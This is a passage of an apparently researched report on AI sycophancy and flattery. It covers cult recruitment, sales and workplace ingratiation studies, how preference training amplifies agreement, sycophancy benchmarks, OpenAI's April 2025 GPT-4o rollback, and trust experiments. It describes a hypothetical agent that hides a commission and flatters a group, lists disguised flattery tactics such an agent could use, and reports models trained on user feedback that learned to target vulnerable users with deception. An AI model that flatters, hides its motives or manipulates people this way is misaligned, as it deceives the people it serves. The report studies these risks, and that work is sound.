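Its proponents drew on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, whose 1961 book examined "thought reform" in Communist China through interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese. Lifton described environments that control communication, demand confession and place doctrine above a person's own experience. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, applied such ideas to cults. Singer's *The process of brainwashing* blames "certain venal types" who have perfected techniques of persuasion. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, later grouped the techniques under control of behaviour,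 information, thought and emotion, and love bombing would fall under control of emotion.

Many of Lifton's Western interviewees had been prisoners, whereas workshop guests could leave. Anthony and Robbins object that the brainwashing account treats psychological pressure as fully equivalent to physical captivity. Barker objects that its proponents rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former ones, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had kidnapped and held until they renounced the group. People who had left on their own were considerably less hostile to the group. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report by a task force led by Singer, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

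Richardson adds in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that the account suited almost everyone because it held only the movement responsible. That may explain why the account was popular, but it doesn't show that the account was false.

The attrition figures are the stronger objection to the claim that the technique was irresistible and irreversible. It failed with nine guests in ten, and its effects usually wore off within two years. Some later proponents claimed instead that it helped groups keep members rather than win them, but the London figures count against that claim too.

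Despite these figures, the recruiters may still have been manipulative. Hosts who deliberately flattered guests and hid which church they represented were impairing those guests' ability to decide. Under the definition El-Sayed and colleagues use for AI, this can count as manipulation even if it seldom works.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the method needs only words. A language model can praise people, remember their interests, avoid disputed subjects and wait to reveal its purpose, and several agents can do this in the same chat. The church had to supply a host for each guest all weekend, while software could give similar attention to thousands of people at little cost. At that scale, even a low success rate could produce many recruits, though there is no reason to expect a rate of 4%.

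The camp helped isolate people in ways that a chat does not, because its hosts filled the guests' time and kept them away from friends who might have objected. A member of the planning group can close the chat and ask someone else about the ticketing company. But people with few close ties are less protected. Some of Lofland and Stark's converts had recently moved and knew hardly anyone nearby, so no one was there to object.

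It is harder to judge whether physical presence mattered. Miss Lee's first American followers professed belief for months, but they began to give the group their time and money only after she moved in with two of them, next door to two more. This suggests that an AI system might win agreement more easily than action. But Lofland and Stark defined intensive contact as daily or even hourly access to members, which in the early 1960s meant living close by. A chatbot offers hourly access from any distance, and the old studies cannot show whether frequent access or physical closeness made the difference.

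The recruits were also unusually willing. The thousand people Barker counted had already agreed to spend days with a religious group, while most people open a chatbot because they want help with a task. Far fewer of them would join a new religion at its urging. Following its advice about a ticketing company is a much smaller step, and researchers can study it with the comparison that the workshops lacked. For example, a language model could spend a week building trust with only half the participants before advising all of them.

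## What do sales and workplace studies show about flattery and rapport?

Researchers have often compared people who received flattery with people who did not. On average, flattery makes people like the flatterer more. It is less reliable for getting a sale, a favour or a promotion, and people who watch it happen tend to think badly of it.

### Being liked and getting what one wants

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, found that ingratiation slightly improved how people rated the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online guide for people who want to earn more money to donate, lists Gordon's averages for each tactic. These averages come from 69 studies and mix laboratory tests with measures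 of career success.

| Tactic | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Opinion conformity | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

The number d is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. These effects are small. With a d of 0.23, a randomly chosen person who experienced opinion conformity would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if conformity had no effect. For flattery, the figure is about 59%.

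The effect of self-presentation varied widely by tactic. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for a poor performance 0.59, while self-promotion slightly lowered ratings. Dividing 69 studies among so many tactics leaves few for each one, so these figures are less certain than the overall average.

*Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes* (Higgins, Judge and Ferris, 2003) pooled 23 studies of how people's influence tactics at work relate to their success. Ingratiation had a correlation of 0.23 with success, so it accounts for about 5% of the differences in success between people. Making a reasoned case with data had a correlation of 0.26. Assertiveness, self-promotion, offering an exchange and appealing to higher management had almost no correlation with success. In ordinary workplaces, then, reasoned argument does at least as well as ingratiation, and employees can use both.

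Neither review can show whether agreement changes decisions. A performance rating is an opinion about the flatterer, whereas the planning agent needs the members to sign with a particular company. The effect on decisions will usually be smaller than the effect on liking, because people don't always follow the suggestions of those they like. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a week of agreement raises the members' liking for the agent by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of liking raises their willingness to follow its advice by 0.3 standard deviations. If agreement affects willingness only through liking, willingness rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations. If 50 people in 100 would have followed the advice anyway, about 56 now do. In this example, a study that measured only liking could suggest an effect more than three times too large.

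Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, examined both steps in real workplaces. Six weeks after employees began working under a new supervisor, they measured the employees' attempts to make a good impression, how much the supervisor liked them and how similar the supervisor felt to them. They collected performance ratings after six months. The results supported the idea that trying to make a good impression raises ratings through liking and perceived similarity, and opinion conformity makes people seem more similar. But the study did not randomly assign employees to be agreeable, and those who tried harder to impress their supervisor may also have worked harder at their jobs.

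### When customers suspect a motive

A shop assistant who compliments a customer may obviously be trying to make a sale, but customers do not always think of this. Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model does not specify when people will use what they know about persuasion. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that this depends on how readily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention the customer has to spare.

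The researchers varied how obvious the salesperson's motive was by having the salesperson compliment the customer either before or after the purchase, since a compliment seems less calculated once the sale is done. They varied how mentally busy people were partly by comparing customers, who have to keep up their side of the conversation, with observers, who only watch. Both groups took the motive into account when it was obvious. When it was less obvious, the customers thought the salesperson more sincere than the observers did.

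In a group chat, then, the person an AI agent praises may be the least able to see through the praise. The treasurer reads that the idea is sensible while working out what the small hall would cost. Another member, who doesn't have to reply, has more attention free to wonder why the agent calls everyone's ideas sensible. Nobody in the chat knows about the commission, however, so even that member may not think of a motive. The participants in these experiments were also judging invented encounters, and they rated the salesperson's sincerity without spending any money.

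Even customers who see the motive may not be fully protected. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave students a leaflet from a new clothes shop that praised the reader's sense of style. The praise was plainly insincere, since the shop had never met them. Students who had time to reflect marked the shop down for its ulterior motive, while those who had to answer quickly rated it more favourably. Chan and Sengupta took this as a sign of an automatic liking that later correction hid but did not remove. The quick judgements were better than the considered ones at predicting students' intentions, some days later, to shop there. The effect depended on wanting the praise, and was weaker among students who had first been led to feel good about themselves.

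One natural remedy is to tell the group about the agent's commission, but if Chan and Sengupta are right, the members could then sincerely say that the agent's praise means nothing to them and still lean towards its advice a week later. The evidence for this is thin. Choosing a clothes shop is a low-stakes decision, and a fast answer only indirectly measures what someone automatically feels. A group that signs a contract also has time to deliberate, which made the students more critical. Gordon's review suggests a position in between, since ingratiation that the target noticed was less effective but, on the guide's reading, still helped the ingratiator somewhat.

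### Repeating people's words and movements

People can build rapport without praising anyone or endorsing an opinion. Rick van Baaren and colleagues tested this in a Dutch restaurant for *Mimicry for Money* (2003). A waitress repeated some customers' orders word for word and acknowledged other orders with a phrase like "coming up". The customers whose words she repeated left tips that were nearly 70% larger. In a second experiment, repeating orders also raised tips above what she received when she behaved normally, so the first result was not simply due to customers tipping less when she didn't repeat their orders.

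The result is striking because a tip is real money, and customers get nothing more from the waitress by leaving one. But repeating an order also reassures customers that they will get the right dish, and they may have been tipping for that reassurance. The waitress also knew which customers she was meant to imitate, so she could have been a little warmer with them in other ways.

In a French electronics department, Céline Jacob, Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues (2011) had sales assistants imitate some customers' words and gestures. Those customers were more likely to buy something and to follow the assistants' suggestions. The study looks like a good test of influence on decisions, but it needs independent replication because Nick Brown and James Heathers, who check published data for errors, have questioned the results of several of Guéguen's other field experiments.

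Virtual reality lets researchers vary imitation alone, whereas a waitress who imitates some customers may also treat them more warmly. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had an animated figure argue to students that they should carry identity cards on campus. The figure copied half the students' head movements after a four-second delay, and for the rest it replayed the head movements of an earlier participant. Students whose movements were copied found the figure more persuasive and likeable, and few of them noticed the copying.

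Later results were weaker. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) had virtual characters copy people's head and upper-body movements during conversations. In their first study, with 50 participants, people felt more rapport with the characters that copied them but did not trust them more. For the second study, with 40 participants, the researchers registered their plan in advance. Copying had no effect on rapport, trust, or how far people relied on the characters' advice in a maze.

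The second study was small enough to miss a modest effect, but it separates rapport, trust and behaviour more carefully than the others, and it found no effect on any of the three. People tip for pleasant service, but following someone through a maze means relying on what they know. The planning agent needs people to rely on what it knows, and the evidence that mimicry produces this kind of reliance is poor.

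### What onlookers think of a flatterer

Flattery affects onlookers differently from its recipient, who has a reason to believe the praise is true that they lack. In *The Slime Effect* (1998), Roos Vonk asked people to judge an employee who was friendly to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. They found this person very dislikeable, more so than someone who was unpleasant to superiors and kind to subordinates. Friendliness to superiors can look like good nature until people see how the same person treats someone who has nothing to offer.

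The planning agent will avoid this judgement as long as it praises all five members, but would risk it by being warm only to whoever held the budget. However, members who see that the agent praises every idea will learn little from its praise of their own.

Onlookers also judge the person who gives in to flattery. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 105 professionals in Singapore, and 69% had seen a colleague flatter their boss. Of those, 39% had seen the boss grant the flatterer a favour, often a pay rise or help with a promotion.

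In one of their experiments, 164 people prepared a short presentation and believed they were competing with another participant for a $10 bonus. Each then read messages in which the supposed competitor told the experimenter how clever they must be and asked for tips. Half the participants saw the experimenter agree to help, and half saw a refusal. On scales from 1 to 7, the participants gave these average ratings:

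| Judgement | Experimenter helped the flatterer | Experimenter refused |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| Warm | 5.11 | 4.58 |
| Lab is fair | 4.10 | 5.17 |
| Would do another study with this experimenter | 4.98 | 5.83 |

The experimenter seemed warmer and no less competent for helping the flatterer, so the damage was mainly to trust in the process. These participants also stood to lose money because of the favour, and would have had reason to complain whatever prompted it. In the planning group, the two members who wanted the other ticketing company are in a similar position. If they think the undecided member sided with the agent because it had been nice, they may conclude that the group did not decide fairly.

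Colleagues can also punish the flatterer. *‘I disdain the company of flatterers!’* (2023) combines a survey of Chinese employees at several points in time with two experiments based on written scenarios. Employees who saw a colleague ingratiate themselves were more inclined to shut that colleague out, because they feared for their own future standing. This reaction was stronger when the two had competing goals, and weaker among employees who thought they got on better with the boss than their colleagues did.

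If fear of losing status drives this, an AI agent should provoke less of it than a person, because the agent does not compete with anyone for promotion. It could still threaten someone's standing indirectly. If it always praises one member's proposals and never praises another's, the second member may resent the first.

Audiences seem to matter even when nobody is competing. John Seiter and Harry Weger (2010) had restaurant staff compliment some dining parties on their choice of food. Compliments raised tips overall, but the benefit shrank as the party grew. This may be because a compliment addressed to a whole table flatters nobody in particular, or because diners can hear the same line being used on everyone else. The study was not designed to tell these explanations apart. A flatterer could avoid the first problem by praising each person for something different, but could avoid the second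 only by speaking to them separately.

### Subtle flattery in company boardrooms

A seat on a company's board depends heavily on recommendations from people who already have one. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006), James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed managers and directors at large American companies. They found that managers who flattered their chief executive, voiced the same opinions and did personal favours were more likely to be appointed to other boards where the chief executive sat or had connections. This behaviour partly made up for the lack of an elite background.

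This is the closest thing in this literature to the planning agent's strategy, because the reward was a real and valuable decision. The chief executive also did not make that decision alone. Other directors heard the recommendation but had not seen the flattery that helped to earn it, so they could not react as onlookers do. An agent in a group could do the same by winning over one respected member in private messages and leaving that member to persuade the rest.

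Westphal and Stern's *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere (Especially If You Are a Male Caucasian)* (2007) reports that women and members of ethnic minorities gained fewer appointments from ingratiating themselves with fellow directors than white men did. The same behaviour can evidently create different amounts of goodwill depending on who it comes from, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these figures to software.

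Directors are experienced people who hear a great deal of flattery, and crude versions should fail with them. Stern and Westphal (2010) asked in *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* what the successful flatterers did differently, and described several ways of disguising the tactic:

- Presenting a compliment as a request for advice, for example by asking how someone managed to close such a difficult deal.
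- Arguing a little before agreeing, so that the other person seems to have won the point.
- Finding out someone's opinions from their friends and then voicing them as one's own.
- Praising someone to their friends, in the hope that word will get back.
- Warning someone that the compliment may embarrass them.

Managers who used these methods were more likely to win appointments. Those with a background in sales, law or politics used them more than those from engineering or accounting. Darren Treadway and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern at lower levels of organizations, where supervisors were less likely to notice ingratiation by politically skilled employees.

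An AI agent could also argue before agreeing. If it raised two objections to the small hall and then let the treasurer persuade it, it would seem more independent than if it had approved at once, and the treasurer would value its approval more. Several of the other methods need a third person to supply information or pass on the praise, so a flatterer has some opportunities in a group that are missing from a private conversation.

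The surveys cannot prove that the flattery caused the appointments. Managers who flatter skillfully are probably good at handling people in general, and boards may value that skill for its own sake. Westphal and Stern could control for a manager's education and career, but they could hardly control for social skill.

In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, Westphal and Stern found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgement and were less likely to change course when the company performed badly. This fits the prediction that agreement entrenches people's views, though this entrenchment need not have hurt the flatterers, who wanted a board seat rather than a new strategy.

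### Status and time

According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, Gordon found flattery to be the best tactic towards superiors, equals and subordinates. It was by far the best towards superiors, even though people suspect flattery most when it comes from a subordinate, who has something to gain. Between equals, opinion conformity worked almost as well. An AI assistant has no settled place in this hierarchy, because it takes instructions as a subordinate does, but people also consult it as they would an expert.

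The evidence is mixed on whether ingratiation works less well over time. Effects were much larger in Gordon's laboratory studies than in the field studies, where the average effect was negative, according to the guide. A reader of the guide proposed that ingratiation works on strangers in a short experiment but fails on colleagues, who have months to see through it. The guide's author replied that the difference between laboratory and field was no longer significant once Gordon accounted for how transparent the ingratiation was. On that reading, time does no harm by itself, but colleagues know how someone normally behaves and notice when it changes.

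Comparing job interviews with jobs suggests that trying to please someone can work better over time. In a 2014 review of structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, Julia Levashina and colleagues found that interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with self-promotion but only 0.13 with ingratiation, meaning tactics aimed at pleasing the interviewer. In the workplace studies that Higgins and colleagues pooled, the correlations were 0.01 for self-promotion and 0.23 for ingratiation. Perhaps liking takes time to develop, while boasting becomes less effective once a supervisor can see the work. But structured interviews are designed to leave little room for liking, so their format may explain part of the difference.

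Higgins's positive average for working life is hard to reconcile with Gordon's negative average for field studies. The two reviews cover different studies and count different things as success, and neither followed the same flatterers long enough to show when the goodwill they had earned grew or ran out. If an AI agent has agreed with everybody since the first day, its colleagues have no earlier, blunter behaviour to compare it with. They would have to notice the pattern by comparing what it tells each of them.

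## Why do deployed assistants agree so readily?

Much of deployed assistants' readiness to agree comes from preference training, which can turn a slight human liking for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Developers also give assistants memory and a friendly manner to make them more useful and pleasant, and both often make the tendency worse. The flatterers in shops and offices wanted something, such as a sale, a good rating or a seat on a board, but a chatbot that praises a bad plan usually has nothing to gain, and usually nobody has told it to flatter.

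### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias towards agreement at each stage of preference training, from people's choices to the reward model to the chatbot. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices released by Anthropic, and had a language model describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but the bias was slight. Truthfulness also helped an answer, and no single feature changed its chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

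The reward model for Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, had a similar bias. Sharma and colleagues used it to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

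Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2. When the researchers instead took the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured became less common. Some sycophancy was present before this stage of training began, so preference training cannot be its only source.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why optimisation can make a model either more or less sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

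Suppose a user states a false belief, and before preference training the model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn another. The usual method of learning rewards from choices then sets the gap between the two rewards at ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β.

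| β | Model agrees, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Model agrees, if raters choose correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

A small bias toward agreement in the raters can therefore become a large one in the model, but training would remove most of the agreement if the raters leaned slightly against it. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of its answers, training with β = 5 would leave it agreeing in less than 0.3%, because there was so little agreement to amplify.

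Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreement. They added false beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking high-scoring answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Even so, a model that had been through full preference training was more sycophantic overall than it was before that training.

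They also derive a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias exactly. In practice, developers would need to reliably detect agreement during training and know which of the user's beliefs are false.

Newer data suggest that raters like agreement less than this explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable answers from three datasets were and judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right.

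The exceptions are large, however. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while the raters for Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3. The bias evidently depends on who is rating and what they think their task is. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own messages, because they share any misconception in them.

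A rater can also be another language model that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. They asked a model to write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

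They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour its opposite. After ten steps, the gap had been only 0.3 points. The final gap is small given that the values were chosen to produce the effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to agree too much even if no human rater likes flattery.

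### How much they agree

The best-known test of social sycophancy is ELEPHANT. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, distinguish four dimensions:

- validation, or telling users that their feelings and views are justified;
- indirectness, or hedging where clear advice is needed;
- framing, or accepting a doubtful assumption in the user's account;
- moral sycophancy, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is.

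They tested 11 models in 2025. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, they compared the models' answers with people's:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The models were about as lenient towards users who had behaved badly. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were, readers had agreed, in the wrong, the models' rates of leniency averaged 46 percentage points above people's. One writer had pretended to his girlfriend to be unemployed, and GPT-4o told him that he seemed to have a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

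Strangers on the internet are a harsh standard, since a friend or a counsellor would probably offer more comfort. The measure of moral sycophancy avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a model is consistent. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer, and used GPT-4o to retell each from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and over 60% for five of the seven models with downloadable weights. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because a retelling can leave out what the narrator did wrong. Still, the pattern is much like the planning agent's praise for both the small hall and the large one.

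The public may see more of this than researchers do. By one count, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy reached the models mainly through an API, the connection that programmers use, whereas most people use an app or a website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares the two for newer models, with 57,000 responses to ELEPHANT's Reddit conflicts. Averaged over the four dimensions, the rates were:

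| Assistant | App or website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

On the measure of moral sycophancy, DeepSeek cleared both parties in 43.0% of conflicts through the website and 82.3% through the API. Companies often add hidden instructions to their consumer products, and instructions to be warm and supportive could explain why the other three assistants had higher rates through their websites. The study could not establish this because outsiders cannot switch the instructions off.

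How sycophantic a model appears depends on the test. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in the original ELEPHANT study but the most sycophantic in an earlier test of agreement with factual claims. Recent models change their answers to factual questions less readily, but they still sometimes accept a user's wrong suggestion. Guo and colleagues selected questions to which GPT-5.4 had given the same answer in all 50 attempts, then had a user suggest a different, incorrect option. The model switched to it 5.5% of the time in economics and 16.6% of the time in medical diagnosis.

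### What memory adds

Most tests use a single message from a user the model has no history with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, researchers at MIT and Penn State asked 38 students to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions over two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without this chat history, and measured how often the models took the user's side.

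A short profile of the user, like the ones that assistants with memory keep, usually had the largest effect. It raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout responded to the full conversation but not to the profile, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Two of the models were also tested on political explanations, which matched a student's own views more closely only when the model could work out what those views were.

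In one study, some models became more agreeable even when given invented conversations unrelated to the user. The study's lead author suggests in Zewe's MIT News article, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found little sign that the length of a conversation affects agreement. A long series of questions about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 percentage points, while a profile that matched the user raised it by 7. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. Perhaps the MIT study's results differed because its invented conversations were chattier than these questions, and the models picked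 up their tone.

All 14 models agreed more when they had the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can therefore offer personalisation without much added sycophancy. An assistant that keeps a profile of each member of the planning group has the information it needs to please each of them individually.

### What warmth does to accuracy

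Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to answer more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and checking conspiracy theories. They were also about 40% more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, according to Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's summary for the Oxford Internet Institute (2026). The effect was strongest when users said they were sad. The warm models scored as well as the originals on standard ability tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

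Training a model to be warm can have this effect even if the training data contains no false statements. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting ordinary answers into warm ones. The rewrites had to keep every factual detail the same while adding reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, as if speaking to a trusted friend. The models apparently generalised from validating feelings to validating beliefs, perhaps because the two often go together in human writing.

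Training a model to be friendly may make it worse at telling people the truth, unless developers also train it to disagree kindly. Rapport may therefore not be a harmless alternative to flattery for a model, even though the waitress who repeated her customers' orders could be friendly without getting the food wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company's fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

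The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. The explanation still fits the conjecture from Shapira and colleagues, since people who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own messages.

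Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI didn't test for it when deciding whether a model was ready. The company released the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

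The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. Users will approve more of a model that has learned to win approval, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. The testers' unease was more informative because they judged the model by OpenAI's written principles as well as by whether they enjoyed talking to it.

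By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to hold back models over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people come to find tiresome, but not with flattery they never notice.

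OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, improved on some measures. In the ELEPHANT study, it was about half as likely as a GPT-4o version from before the faulty update to tell both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault. But when a statement rested on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", GPT-5 accepted the assumption in about 95% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

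### Is this a strategy?

Du and colleagues give two more reasons to see AI sycophancy as a by-product without an aim. Unlike skilled human flatterers, who create openings for praise, chatbots mostly wait for users to state a view before agreeing with it. They also apply the same statistical tendencies to everyone, whereas people adapt their flattery to its target. The GPT-4o episode supports this view too, since OpenAI did not want a flattering model and withdrew it within days.

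Training can teach a model which users to flatter. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking, and the models learned to deceive and manipulate. One told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of users were susceptible to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

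Selective manipulation of this kind is hard to see in averages. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, its overall rate of misbehaviour rises by at most two percentage points, and an A/B test might well show that people like the model. Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to filter bad examples out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

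The experiment was designed to reveal a danger and does not show how common it is. The users were language models playing roles, and the researchers had deliberately made some of those roles susceptible. Companies combine user feedback with other rewards that can restrain its influence, though the GPT-4o update shows that this can fail.

Other research suggests that models treat users differently even without such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models given no user profile agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, but 14.0% of the time with those who seemed open to it. The warm models in the Oxford study were most likely to confirm a false belief when the user was sad. Models don't need an aim to behave this way, because human writers also contradict touchy or unhappy people less often.

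These experiments also don't test whether a model will gain approval by agreeing and then use it to get something else. Williams and colleagues rewarded their models for approval itself, so, unlike a model rewarded for getting a contract signed, these models had no incentive to earn approval first and use it later.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. Each model made its case in a single message, so it had no chance to build rapport first.

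The everyday agreeableness of chatbots is therefore probably a by-product, but it can most strongly affect the people who are least able to resist it.

### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the faulty update. The 2025 text said that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them, and that it should not change its stance just to agree with them. It also barred the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

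Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that its model Claude should not be sycophantic, flatter people, or try to make them use it more than is good for them. Claude may be tactful, but not at the expense of honesty. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. The planning agent, which did not mention its commission, would fail that test.

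The two documents say less about serving several people at once. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of the operator, the business that deploys the model, and the operator's instructions above the user's. This ranking settles a dispute between the operator and the treasurer, but not one between the treasurer and the organiser, who are both users. Faithfulness to human intent does not settle it either, because the two intend different things.

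Anthropic's constitution goes a little further by allowing for several users with authority over different matters, such as one who is in charge of a project's design and another who controls its resources. An assistant that followed this would ask who decides on the hall before endorsing either plan. The constitution also says Claude should be honest and considerate towards people it does not represent, such as the other side in a negotiation.

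A model may not follow a written rule well. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating or less indirect where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every request or to almost none. An assistant that withholds all comfort from a grieving user avoids flattery, but it hasn't learned when agreement is deserved.

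## Does an AI's agreement earn trust, and does that trust change later decisions?

Deployed assistants readily agree with people, but this gives them influence only if people trust them more for it and then act on that trust. Experiments suggest that people trust an agreeable AI somewhat more, unless it praises them too much. There is much less evidence that this trust changes what people later decide about something else. In one small experiment, after a week of conversation with a friendly AI, people often did what it asked, but nobody talked to a less friendly AI for comparison. Much larger experiments on political opinion found that AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information.

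### How much trust agreement earns

People respond to a computer's flattery even when they know it means nothing. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that praised some of them and gave others only generic feedback. Some of those it praised knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the people who got generic feedback did. They reacted much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

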